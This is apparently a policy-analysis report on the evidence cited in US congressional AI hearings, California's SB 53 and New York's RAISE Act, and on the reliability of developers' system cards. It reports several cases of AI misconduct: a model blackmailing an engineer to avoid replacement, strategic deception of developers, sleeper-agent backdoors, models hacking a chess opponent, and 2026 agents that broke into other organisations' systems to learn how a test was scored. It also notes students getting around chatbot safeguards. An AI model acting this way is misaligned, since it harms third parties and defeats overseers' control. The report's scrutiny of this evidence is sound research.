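Clark's written statement contains a single footnote, to a Council on Foreign Relations article on computer chips. He gave no references for his claims about model behaviour, most of which came from Anthropic's own tests. In one of those tests, a staged scenario, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Clark called this "an extreme experimental situation" and said the company had not yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

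Clark went into much more detail about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that competes with Anthropic. Anthropic had asked the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused to answer four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark wrote that a model should refuse about half of such questions, and the Claude models only just met that standard. On another test, in which models had to speed up the training of a different AI system, the updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer.

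Congress should treat these comparisons with some caution, because Anthropic chose the questions and ran the tests while asking the same committee for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Clark argued that good tests must stay private so that developers can't game them. He has a point, but privacy also keeps outsiders from repeating the tests. To his credit, he reported an unflattering result, that R1 outperformed the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in one biological-weapons test. He also urged the government to build its own tests, which would let officials check such figures without making the questions public.

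The only AI research Clark identified was a 2024 Anthropic preprint on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden behaviour. He took it as a sign that tests can struggle to detect some risks, and concluded that it matters even more whether people can trust the companies that build the models. The finding could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if tests can miss hidden behaviour, a developer's own clean test results deserve less trust, and so do the refusal counts elsewhere in Clark's statement.

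Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about both pieces of research and whether he should worry that an AI might use his bank information against him. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the exchange. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research, and he called for more of it and for close study of Chinese models. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Dunn had taken the company's findings seriously, but Clark's answer gave him little reason to be reassured, since publishing research on a problem doesn't fix it. In Mowshowitz's account, Dunn did not ask whether anyone outside Anthropic had repeated the work.

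Other evidence that day was even less rigorous. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played what he said was a clip from *The Matrix* to warn of AI escaping human control. Beall cited Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners on the same danger. He also told the committee that it urgently needed data, and proposed a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control.

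### A study of the Senate's oversight hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) argues that witnesses and senators used common assumptions about AI in place of evidence. Leach studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the two above. Twenty-one witnesses spoke, and the recordings run to 15 hours. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of one to six lines by theme.

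Speakers repeatedly assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values and had to stay ahead of China. One of Leach's examples is Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing, and Leach calculates that it is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

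Leach also finds that senators tended to drop the qualifications in what witnesses told them. Blumenthal's remark about superhuman AI being a couple of years away is a good example, but the one Leach uses from him is weaker. She quotes him listing "enormously productive uses" of AI, such as curing cancer, as if they were established facts. In the official transcript, just after her quotation ends, the same sentence calls them "potentially productive uses".

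Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight from industry alone and three who combine industry with academic or ethics research. She set out to look for industry's influence, and she illustrates each theme with selected quotations without counting how often it came up. Most of the claims she criticises concern benefits and the feasibility of regulation. Her study, itself a preprint, makes a reasonable case that big claims went unchallenged, but it does not measure how often witnesses supported claims about risk with research.

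### Hearings in 2026

More recent hearings draw on similar kinds of sources, but there is too little material to establish a trend. In April 2026, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on the theft of American AI technology. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists three witnesses, all from think tanks. One of them, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, submitted a statement on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. His footnotes cite a report that he and two colleagues had published 16 days earlier, a letter from OpenAI to the committee, and a paper by DeepSeek.

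Mahmood wrote that all the major US developers had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. These accusations differ from the laboratory findings of 2023 and 2025 because the developers were alleging that something had happened to them. The claims are less speculative than a forecast about biological weapons but no easier for a committee to check, because the developers hold the account records that would prove them.

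The choice of witnesses also varied with the subject. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, testified about the administration's AI plan (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). In June the witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity included an executive from Google's threat intelligence group, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (founded by leading developers), and the chief executive of a security start-up (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Companies in these positions see attacks that few others do, so committees that want current information have good reason to invite them, even though they have products to defend or sell.

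### What members asked about the evidence

No senator at the July 2023 hearing asked whether a study had passed peer review, and the issue did not come up when senators questioned the former insiders in September 2024. Mowshowitz's account of the June 2025 hearing does not mention it either. Members may still have cared about peer review, since their staff may have looked into the sources beforehand.

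Members did test the evidence in other ways, mostly by asking about financial interests and institutional ties. These questions bear on independence, which peer review does not guarantee. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. He later remarked that executives who had praised AI to the subcommittee always seemed to have a financial interest in it. In 2025, Representative Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had worked in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

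Bengio told senators that academic researchers are "not perfect" but provide a good yardstick, because many have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations. Mitchell put more weight on repeating the work, telling Senator Alex Padilla that independent examination, including reproducing a company's results, would help hold developers to their claims about their models. Padilla had asked about a new agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner expected much of the institute's testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to rely on the institute to learn how well it was going.

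Blumenthal came closest to asking about scientific quality. In July 2023 he said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company, as he recalled Amodei telling him, had used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether the law should require testers to have particular qualifications. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but warned that researchers could trust a test and later discover it had not worked. He wanted rules that could change as people learned which tests were reliable.

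## What evidence stands behind state laws on frontier AI?

The first state laws on frontier AI name almost none of the evidence behind them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, opens with 16 legislative findings, statements of fact that the legislature believes justify the law, but they identify only one document. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with no findings. Legislators could learn more from staff analyses of the bills, and the bills' sponsors made further claims in statements and press releases. One staff analysis of SB 53 has 43 footnotes, but only one cites a journal article, which is about a drug-design system that the law would not cover.

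### Findings in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) had four findings, and only one dealt with danger. In it, the legislature declared that future AI, without proper human controls, "may also have the potential to be used to create novel threats", including weapons of mass destruction. It gave no source. Because the finding concerns what future systems might make possible, no test of an existing model could have refuted it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

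AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text of SB 53, which has 16 findings. The first two are close copies of SB 1047's. In the main finding about danger, the legislature declares that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This finding is true if anyone has that concern. The legislature also declares that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. That finding is easier to test, because anyone could read what the companies have published.

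The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained no findings when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and neither did the revised version that the Senate passed in June. Findings were added only after Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring the act closer to California's law. The New York State Assembly's (2026) text of the amendments, introduced in January, lists ten findings, all adapted from California's SB 53. The drafters replaced California with New York, so each state's text declares that the state "is leading the world" in AI, and both list wildfire forecasting among the benefits. The New York drafters left out the two findings that mention California's expert working group and named no other source in their place. They also cut the references to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, leaving a concern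 about unspecified catastrophic risks.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection concerned drafting, whereas Newsom had also asked for better evidence.

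| Bill text | Findings | Sources named in the findings | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, September 2024 | 4 | None | A way to shut models down, yearly outside audits, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as introduced, March 2025 | 0 | None | A safety plan, yearly outside audits, no deployment at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as passed, June 2025 | 0 | None | A safety plan, no deployment at unreasonable risk |
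| SB 53, as enacted, September 2025 | 16 | The California Report on Frontier AI Policy and unspecified hearing testimony | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports |
| RAISE Act amendments, Assembly text, January 2026 | 10 | None | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports |

The strictest legislative texts contain the fewest findings. The RAISE Act, as passed, would have allowed penalties of up to $30 million for a repeat violation, but the legislature gave no factual justification in the bill. SB 53 has more findings, yet it mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The number of findings is therefore not a reliable measure of how much evidence legislators had or thought they needed.

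### What courts ask of findings

Findings can be this thin partly because courts seldom require more. When a company challenges an ordinary economic regulation under the US Constitution, the court asks only whether the legislature could rationally have believed that the law would serve a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that such a law "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", so a legislature can meet this test without citing a preprint or a journal article.

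Courts examine laws that restrict speech more closely. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, which concerned rules for cable television, the Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on psychological studies, many of them from peer-reviewed journals, but the Court judged the studies by what they could prove and found that they showed at best a correlation between games and aggression.

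This stricter approach could matter for SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish information about risk, because companies sometimes challenge such duties as compelled speech. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California held that parts of another state law probably violated the First Amendment. Those parts required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It is uncertain whether a court would treat reports on AI risk the same way. If it did, California would need more than a finding of concern to defend SB 53.

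According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 1047, the state constitution requires any law that limits public access to officials' meetings or writings to come with findings that show what interest the limit protects and why it needs protection. SB 1047 needed such findings because it would have exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests. Legislators had no similar duty to support their claim about weapons.

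### The California Report as a source

Of the findings in SB 53, (o) comes closest to citing evidence. In it, the legislature declares that the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and "testimony from legislative hearings" reflect advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. The finding doesn't include the witnesses' names or the dates they testified, so a reader cannot look the testimony up.

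The report is easier to trace. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned it from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published the final version in June 2025. It has at least 90 references, so a reader looking for the experiments behind the law must go from the finding to the report and then to the report's sources. Much of the report is advice on transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation and which models to cover. This makes it a natural source for finding (c), in which the legislature endorses the group's "sound principles", but a less direct one for finding (o), in which the legislature relies on it for facts about what AI can do.

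The warning about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control had already appeared in several documents. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and a loss of human control over AI among risks for which evidence was gradually emerging. It added that experts interpreted this evidence differently and that some thought such risks were decades away. The California Report used almost the same words. According to a letter from supporters of SB 53, its working group described the evidence for some risks as "unclear but growing". The letter is printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a guide for senators before their final vote. Earlier in the guide, a statement from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, mentions the report's "growing evidence for risk of severe harm" but omits the word "unclear".

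The shared wording suggests that the working group took its list from the international report, so a legislator who saw both reports cited for these risks should not treat them as two independent assessments. The legislature was more careful in its finding than Wiener was in his statement, because it mentioned only a concern.

The Senate guide has no footnotes in its background pages and relies heavily on quotations from the bill's supporters. Some of these were out of date. Wiener's statement and the supporters' letter both describe a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the bill covers, but the amendments of 5 September had removed that power. The guide's summary describes the amended version correctly, so the document contains two incompatible accounts of the bill.

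Opponents quoted the California Report too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited its advice against thresholds based on developer size, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Supporters acknowledged in their letter that the report does not endorse any particular bill. The report was useful to both sides largely because the governor had commissioned it, so dismissing it would have been awkward for him.

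### The footnotes in the SB 53 analysis

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote their analysis of SB 53 when the bill was close to final passage. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 37 votes to none, and the Assembly passed the final one by 45 to 7 the day after the committee's September hearing. The footnotes in the analysis are therefore unlikely to have shaped the bill, since the two sides had largely finished negotiating its text. They showed members the evidence behind it.

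The first 13 notes accompany a general account of frontier models, and the next 21 accompany the discussion of their risks. The notes are sorted by type below.

| Type of source | Frontier models (notes 1–13) | Risks (notes 14–34) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| News stories | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Papers cited from arXiv | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Books | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Web pages of companies or their executives | 2 | 1 | 3 |
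| System cards | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other web pages | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| California Report | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Journal articles | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Statements by advocacy groups | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Definition with no source | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Note 33 refers back to the source in note 32, a one-sentence statement about extinction risk, but cites pages 123 to 126. Those pages fit the International AI Safety Report, so the table treats the note as a citation of that report. Of the last nine notes in the analysis, eight cite the California Report and one cites the RAISE Act. The two government-commissioned reports account for 18 of the 43 notes, nine each. Members relied on expert panels' judgments of the research far more often than on individual studies.

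Staff also cited some news stories in place of the research they covered. They cited *Time* for a study in which AI models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent, and NBC News for a secret experiment in which researchers sent chatbots to argue with Reddit users. A count of cited papers would miss both studies. Readers who follow these citations get even less information than they would from a preprint, because a news story rarely gives the full method.

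Two of the four arXiv papers had already passed peer review. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the experiment on persuasion by Salvi and colleagues in May 2025, under a new title. The 2024 ICLR conference accepted the study by Sharma and colleagues of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users or agree with them. The other two papers, by Soice and colleagues on biological weapons and by Meinke and colleagues on AI systems that deceive their developers, appear to have had no peer-reviewed version by the date of the hearing.

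Staff probably cited the copies they had on hand, perhaps from an earlier analysis, without checking whether a journal or conference had since accepted the papers. The pattern does not suggest that they preferred unreviewed work. Citing the published versions would have taken little effort and shown members that specialists had assessed the papers.

SB 53 limits catastrophic risks to those involving a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Only the two unreviewed arXiv papers are about risks on that list, namely biological weapons and loss of control. The two reviewed papers are about persuasion and flattery.

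The one journal article, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, concerns a listed danger. It describes how researchers reversed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. But that system was specialised, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data with enormous computing power. So none of the individual studies that staff cited from a journal or from arXiv was both peer reviewed and about a frontier model posing one of the risks that the bill addresses. The International AI Safety Report, which staff cited for cyberattacks and loss of control, fills part of that gap by summarising other research.

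For biological weapons, staff relied on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in the paper by Soice and colleagues. Within an hour, students using chatbots got around the safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA companies that might not screen orders. Staff did not mention any comparison with students who had only a search engine. Yet the California Report, which they quote four pages later, advises policymakers to ask how much risk AI adds to what people could already do with earlier tools.

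The specific examples for loss of control came from a book, two system cards, the *Time* story and the preprint by Meinke and colleagues. One example, from the Claude 4 system card, was the staged blackmail test that Jack Clark had described to Congress in June. Anthropic, which published the card, supported SB 53. Under the bill, a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception does not count as a reportable incident, so the behaviour that staff used to explain the danger would not itself have triggered a report to the state.

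At least one error in the analysis came from staff misreading the word "bots", which peer review of the underlying figures could not have prevented. Staff wrote that chatbots "make up 50% of all internet activity" and cited a *Forbes* story whose headline is about bots. Bots include all kinds of automated programs, such as those that index web pages for search engines, and few of them hold conversations.

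### How staff described the uncertainty

Committee staff were fairly open about how little evidence there was for the gravest risks. They separated harms that had already happened, such as deepfakes and bias, from "less-established risks" still under scientific debate, which they called more speculative. They quoted the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting while the danger may grow. They wrote that experts disagreed considerably about rogue or deceptive AI, partly because of "a small, albeit growing, body of evidence". They also cited a *New York Times* article by a journalist sceptical that human-level AI would arrive soon.

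Staff did not apply this caution in the part of the analysis that explains the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. They asked whether "there [is] an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur" and answered that a frontier model can guide a user in making a previously unknown and deadly pathogen, and can find exploitable weaknesses in software by itself. Neither claim has a footnote. Four pages earlier, they had written that chatbots could enable untrained people to create biological weapons "at least in theory". A member who turned straight to the explanation of the bill would have seen the stronger claim without the qualification or the source.

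The main argument for SB 53 depends less on these claims than an argument for a ban would. Staff quoted the California Report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The report argues that AI companies know the most about their models' risks and that the public needs access to that knowledge. If officials lack good evidence because companies hold it, that is a reason to require disclosure, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

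### What sponsors told the public

The New York sponsors made firmer claims in press releases, which allow more freedom than legislative findings do. Gounardes (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the chance to address severe risks might soon close. He supported this by quoting one unnamed report, apparently the California Report, to which the release links. One working group's warning is weak evidence of a consensus. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which marked Hochul's signature in December, repeated both the claim and the quotation.

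Both releases also cite the International AI Safety Report for its list of possible dangers, and neither mentions that experts disagreed about the evidence. The August release links to the arXiv copy of the report, so a count of preprints based on web addresses would include it, although it is a government-commissioned synthesis. Other releases link to companies' own material. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) links to an OpenAI system card, and another release on the New York State Senate website links to an Anthropic post in favour of targeted regulation.

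### The yearly review of "scientific literature"

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The aim is to keep them in line with technological developments, "scientific literature" and widely accepted standards. The act does not define "scientific literature", and the section in the AGORA text does not require it to be peer reviewed. AI researchers usually publish first and seek review later, so the department could reasonably read the term to include preprints.

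The review concerns only which models and companies the law covers, so the department does not have to reassess whether AI could help someone make a weapon. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that let companies know before training whether the law will apply to them, and that outsiders can verify. The current definition depends on a single number, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Committee staff expected that number to become less useful as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

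The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a law to change the definitions. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck contrasts this with New York, where the amended act lets regulators write rules themselves. The New York State Assembly text also requires a new office in the state's financial regulator to report each year from 2028 on safety incidents, relevant developments and any changes it recommends to the law. The text does not mention scientific literature when it describes this duty.

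New York dropped a requirement that could have made future evidence easier to check. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. The transparency requirements in the 2026 text don't include this duty. Under them, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, which they may do in a system card.

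## How far can officials rely on what developers report about their own models?

Officials can rely most on a developer's report when the company admits something damaging and outsiders can check it, and least when the company offers reassurance based on tests nobody else can repeat. A system card often contains both, and people who quote one tend to leave out the conditions attached to a result, as happened with two claims from 2025, one about blackmail and the other about biological threats. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Members of Congress asked for the logs behind the companies' accounts but had not received them by early September.

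### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a group of tests set in a fictional company. Anthropic's staff told the model to act as an assistant there and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They also gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

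Anthropic reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of "rollouts", or runs of the scenario, when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not give that rate, or the number of runs, in its account of the test. Its earlier models also resorted to blackmail, though less often.

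The designers let the model choose only between blackmailing the engineer and accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore how often the model chose blackmail over acceptance in a situation designed to tempt it. The rate of blackmail in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise, which the test did not measure. Anthropic wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. That is compatible with the 84%, because a behaviour can be hard to provoke but frequent in the few scenarios that provoke it. The company concluded that its findings did not amount to "a major new risk".

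Journalists picked up the result within days, and some reported more of the test conditions than others. Fortune (2025) noted that the designers had "denied ethical options" to the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made clear that the emails were fictional but said the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions", which could mean two runs or most of them. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure without the scenario. The article also quoted a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model deceived strategically more than any other it had studied. Apollo had tested an early snapshot, not the model Anthropic released.

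Officials used the result in June and September. When Jack Clark told Congress about such a test, he kept the caveat about extreme conditions, but he described an executive rather than an engineer, so he may have meant a related test. Representative Neal Dunn asked about his bank information, an everyday concern that a test in a staged office could not resolve. Committee staff in California later cited the card's test as an example of loss of control. This stretches the result a little, because the test showed what the model would try when it had few options, but not whether it could have carried out a threat in a real company or whether anyone would have stopped it.

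### OpenAI's claim about biological threats

When the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Gounardes announced it in a press release that quoted an OpenAI system card. According to the release, OpenAI had found that its newest model could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". The release added that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

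Both quotations are accurate and come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers two models the company had launched that April. The release left out the card's next sentence, which says that "this risk is limited" because such experts already know a great deal. It also left out that OpenAI's internal safety group had placed both models below the company's High threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

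OpenAI based its assessment on four sets of questions. For some of them, it used "helpful-only" versions of the models, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests and which the public cannot use.

| Questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage; the versions meant for release refused all the operational planning steps |
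| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that go wrong | Every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 short-answer questions on errors in laboratory protocols | Every version of the two models scored below the experts' consensus of 54%, and only one beat the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | No version of the two models beat the experts' consensus of 80%, but all of them beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |

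These tests measure knowledge and none of them put a novice in a laboratory, so the card doesn't show whether the models' help would enable anyone to make a dangerous agent. Nor does it show how much that help adds to what a search engine offers. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more ability. It also warned that models able to browse the internet could get inflated scores by looking up the answers. Gounardes's readers therefore missed caveats that the results could understate or overstate the models' ability.

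The claim was also older than the release suggests. William Saunders had told senators much the same about OpenAI's o1 model nine months earlier. The "on the cusp" passage, which refers to "our models" in general, repeats one in the system card for deep research, another OpenAI product. A legislator comparing the documents would have learned that OpenAI had been giving this warning for some time and had not yet found that a model had crossed the threshold.

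A week after the release, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent as High. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card, this was a precaution, and the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An official would therefore be wrong to cite the decision as proof of the danger.

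Gounardes used the card to argue that large developers should have a safety plan. The quotations are fairly good evidence for that, since a company that expects its models to become dangerous soon has reason to plan for it. They would be weak evidence that people with no training could already use the models to make a weapon, because that claim is not in the card.

### What developers gain and lose by reporting

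The main reason to use system cards is that there is often no other evidence. Before a release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, its card was the only detailed account of how the model behaved under pressure. An official who refused to read developers' reports would have had to wait for independent tests while the public was already using the model.

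Readers also have good reason to believe an admission that hurts the company making it. American courts use the same reasoning when they admit some out-of-court statements as evidence because a reasonable person would have said something so damaging only if it were true. Anthropic's card contains several such admissions, and it is hard to see how the company would gain by inventing them. Early versions of the model readily took actions like planning terrorist attacks when prompted, and one of the remedies was to restore a dataset that staff had accidentally left out of training. The card also includes Apollo's advice not to deploy the early snapshot, even inside the company.

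Anthropic's response deserves less confidence than Apollo's warning, which came from outside the company. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely to the early snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said it had since reduced. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied on similar tests of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This may well be right, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for it.

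The blackmail result and the "on the cusp" warning are harder to classify as admissions. Both are alarming, but they also make the models sound powerful and the companies sound careful, which may appeal to customers and investors. Anthropic also publicly supported regulation, so evidence of danger helped its political case. These incentives don't make the results false, but officials can't assume that the companies published them against their own interests.

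A developer also chooses the tests, and can leave gaps in them. In a letter that Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released on 10 August 2026, House Democrats wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged in February that it had no robust tests of whether its models could work alone for long periods. They wrote that the company released a model that same month without certain safeguards, on the ground that the model lacked this ability. If their account is right, OpenAI ruled out an ability that it had no robust way to test for.

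Developers also decide when to publish a system card, unless a law sets the date. Fortune noted in May 2025 that Google and OpenAI had been criticised for late or missing cards for their latest models. Uneven disclosure puts the more open company at a disadvantage, because reporters can write about blackmail by a model only if a developer has tested for it and published the results. An official who compares companies by the number of alarming results in their cards will tend to penalise the ones that test most.

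Outsiders can repeat some developers' tests but not others. Claude Opus 4 was publicly available, so other researchers could build a similar scenario and see whether it tried blackmail. They could not repeat some of OpenAI's biology tests, because the company had not published one of the question sets and did not offer the helpful-only versions to the public. There are good reasons to withhold both, since private questions are harder to game, as Clark had argued, and a model that refuses nothing could be dangerous. Still, the blackmail result is easier to check than those biology results, even though it sounds less credible.

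In December 2025, two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote to eight AI companies to ask for more timely and consistent disclosure, according to the Office of Sen. Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). They called public reports such as system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI models. The comparison is generous, because the law sets the format of a food label and any competent laboratory can buy the product and check whether the label is accurate.

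### System cards under SB 53

The developers published both cards voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish some of the same information. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The developer carries out the assessments under a framework that it writes itself, so it still decides what to test.

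The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that relied on a sensible test that later turned out to be wrong, but not one that made a reckless claim it sincerely believed. The word "misleading" may also cover a summary that leaves out a bad result, although the state would first have to find out that the result existed.

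When developers redact a document for a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets or security, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with the power to demand the original could then compare the two versions, but ordinary readers would know only that something was missing.

This gives officials somewhat more reason to believe a positive statement in a card, but the effect depends on what the statement is about. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A statement like OpenAI's about biological threats clearly concerns such a risk. A false figure for how often a model resorts to blackmail in a fictional office might not count, though a lawyer could argue that it bears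 on whether the model would evade its developer's control.

The public duty also begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. A large developer sends summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but the public cannot obtain them. The public also cannot obtain the reports that developers must file within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on these incidents, with anonymous and combined figures.

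### The disclosures of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder it suspected was an AI agent had entered its systems. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that models it was testing were responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in June that they had filed to sell shares to the public, according to CFO Dive. Neither had an obvious reason to invent such a story at that time, so the basic admissions are highly credible.

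These disclosures were less voluntary than they may look. Hugging Face had made its announcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. Anthropic began to review its old tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest of its incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, as Casar (2026) later pointed out in a letter. Even an honest developer can report only what it has noticed, so no system card Anthropic published that spring could have warned officials about these break-ins.

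By late July, Hugging Face had published a long technical report on the attack, while OpenAI had released only a few points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, but it was less technical than Hugging Face's and did not include the instructions that staff had given the models, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

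OpenAI had also invited three outside reviewers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two because the company asked them back twice, once to give them fuller records after they complained of gaps. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited how many passages of the models' reasoning they could quote. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

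The reviewers disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from giving outsiders access, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

Even on these terms, the review produced a different explanation of the models' behavior. The early disclosures suggested that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. After reading the records, the reviewers concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If OpenAI had investigated alone, Congress might have had only the first explanation.

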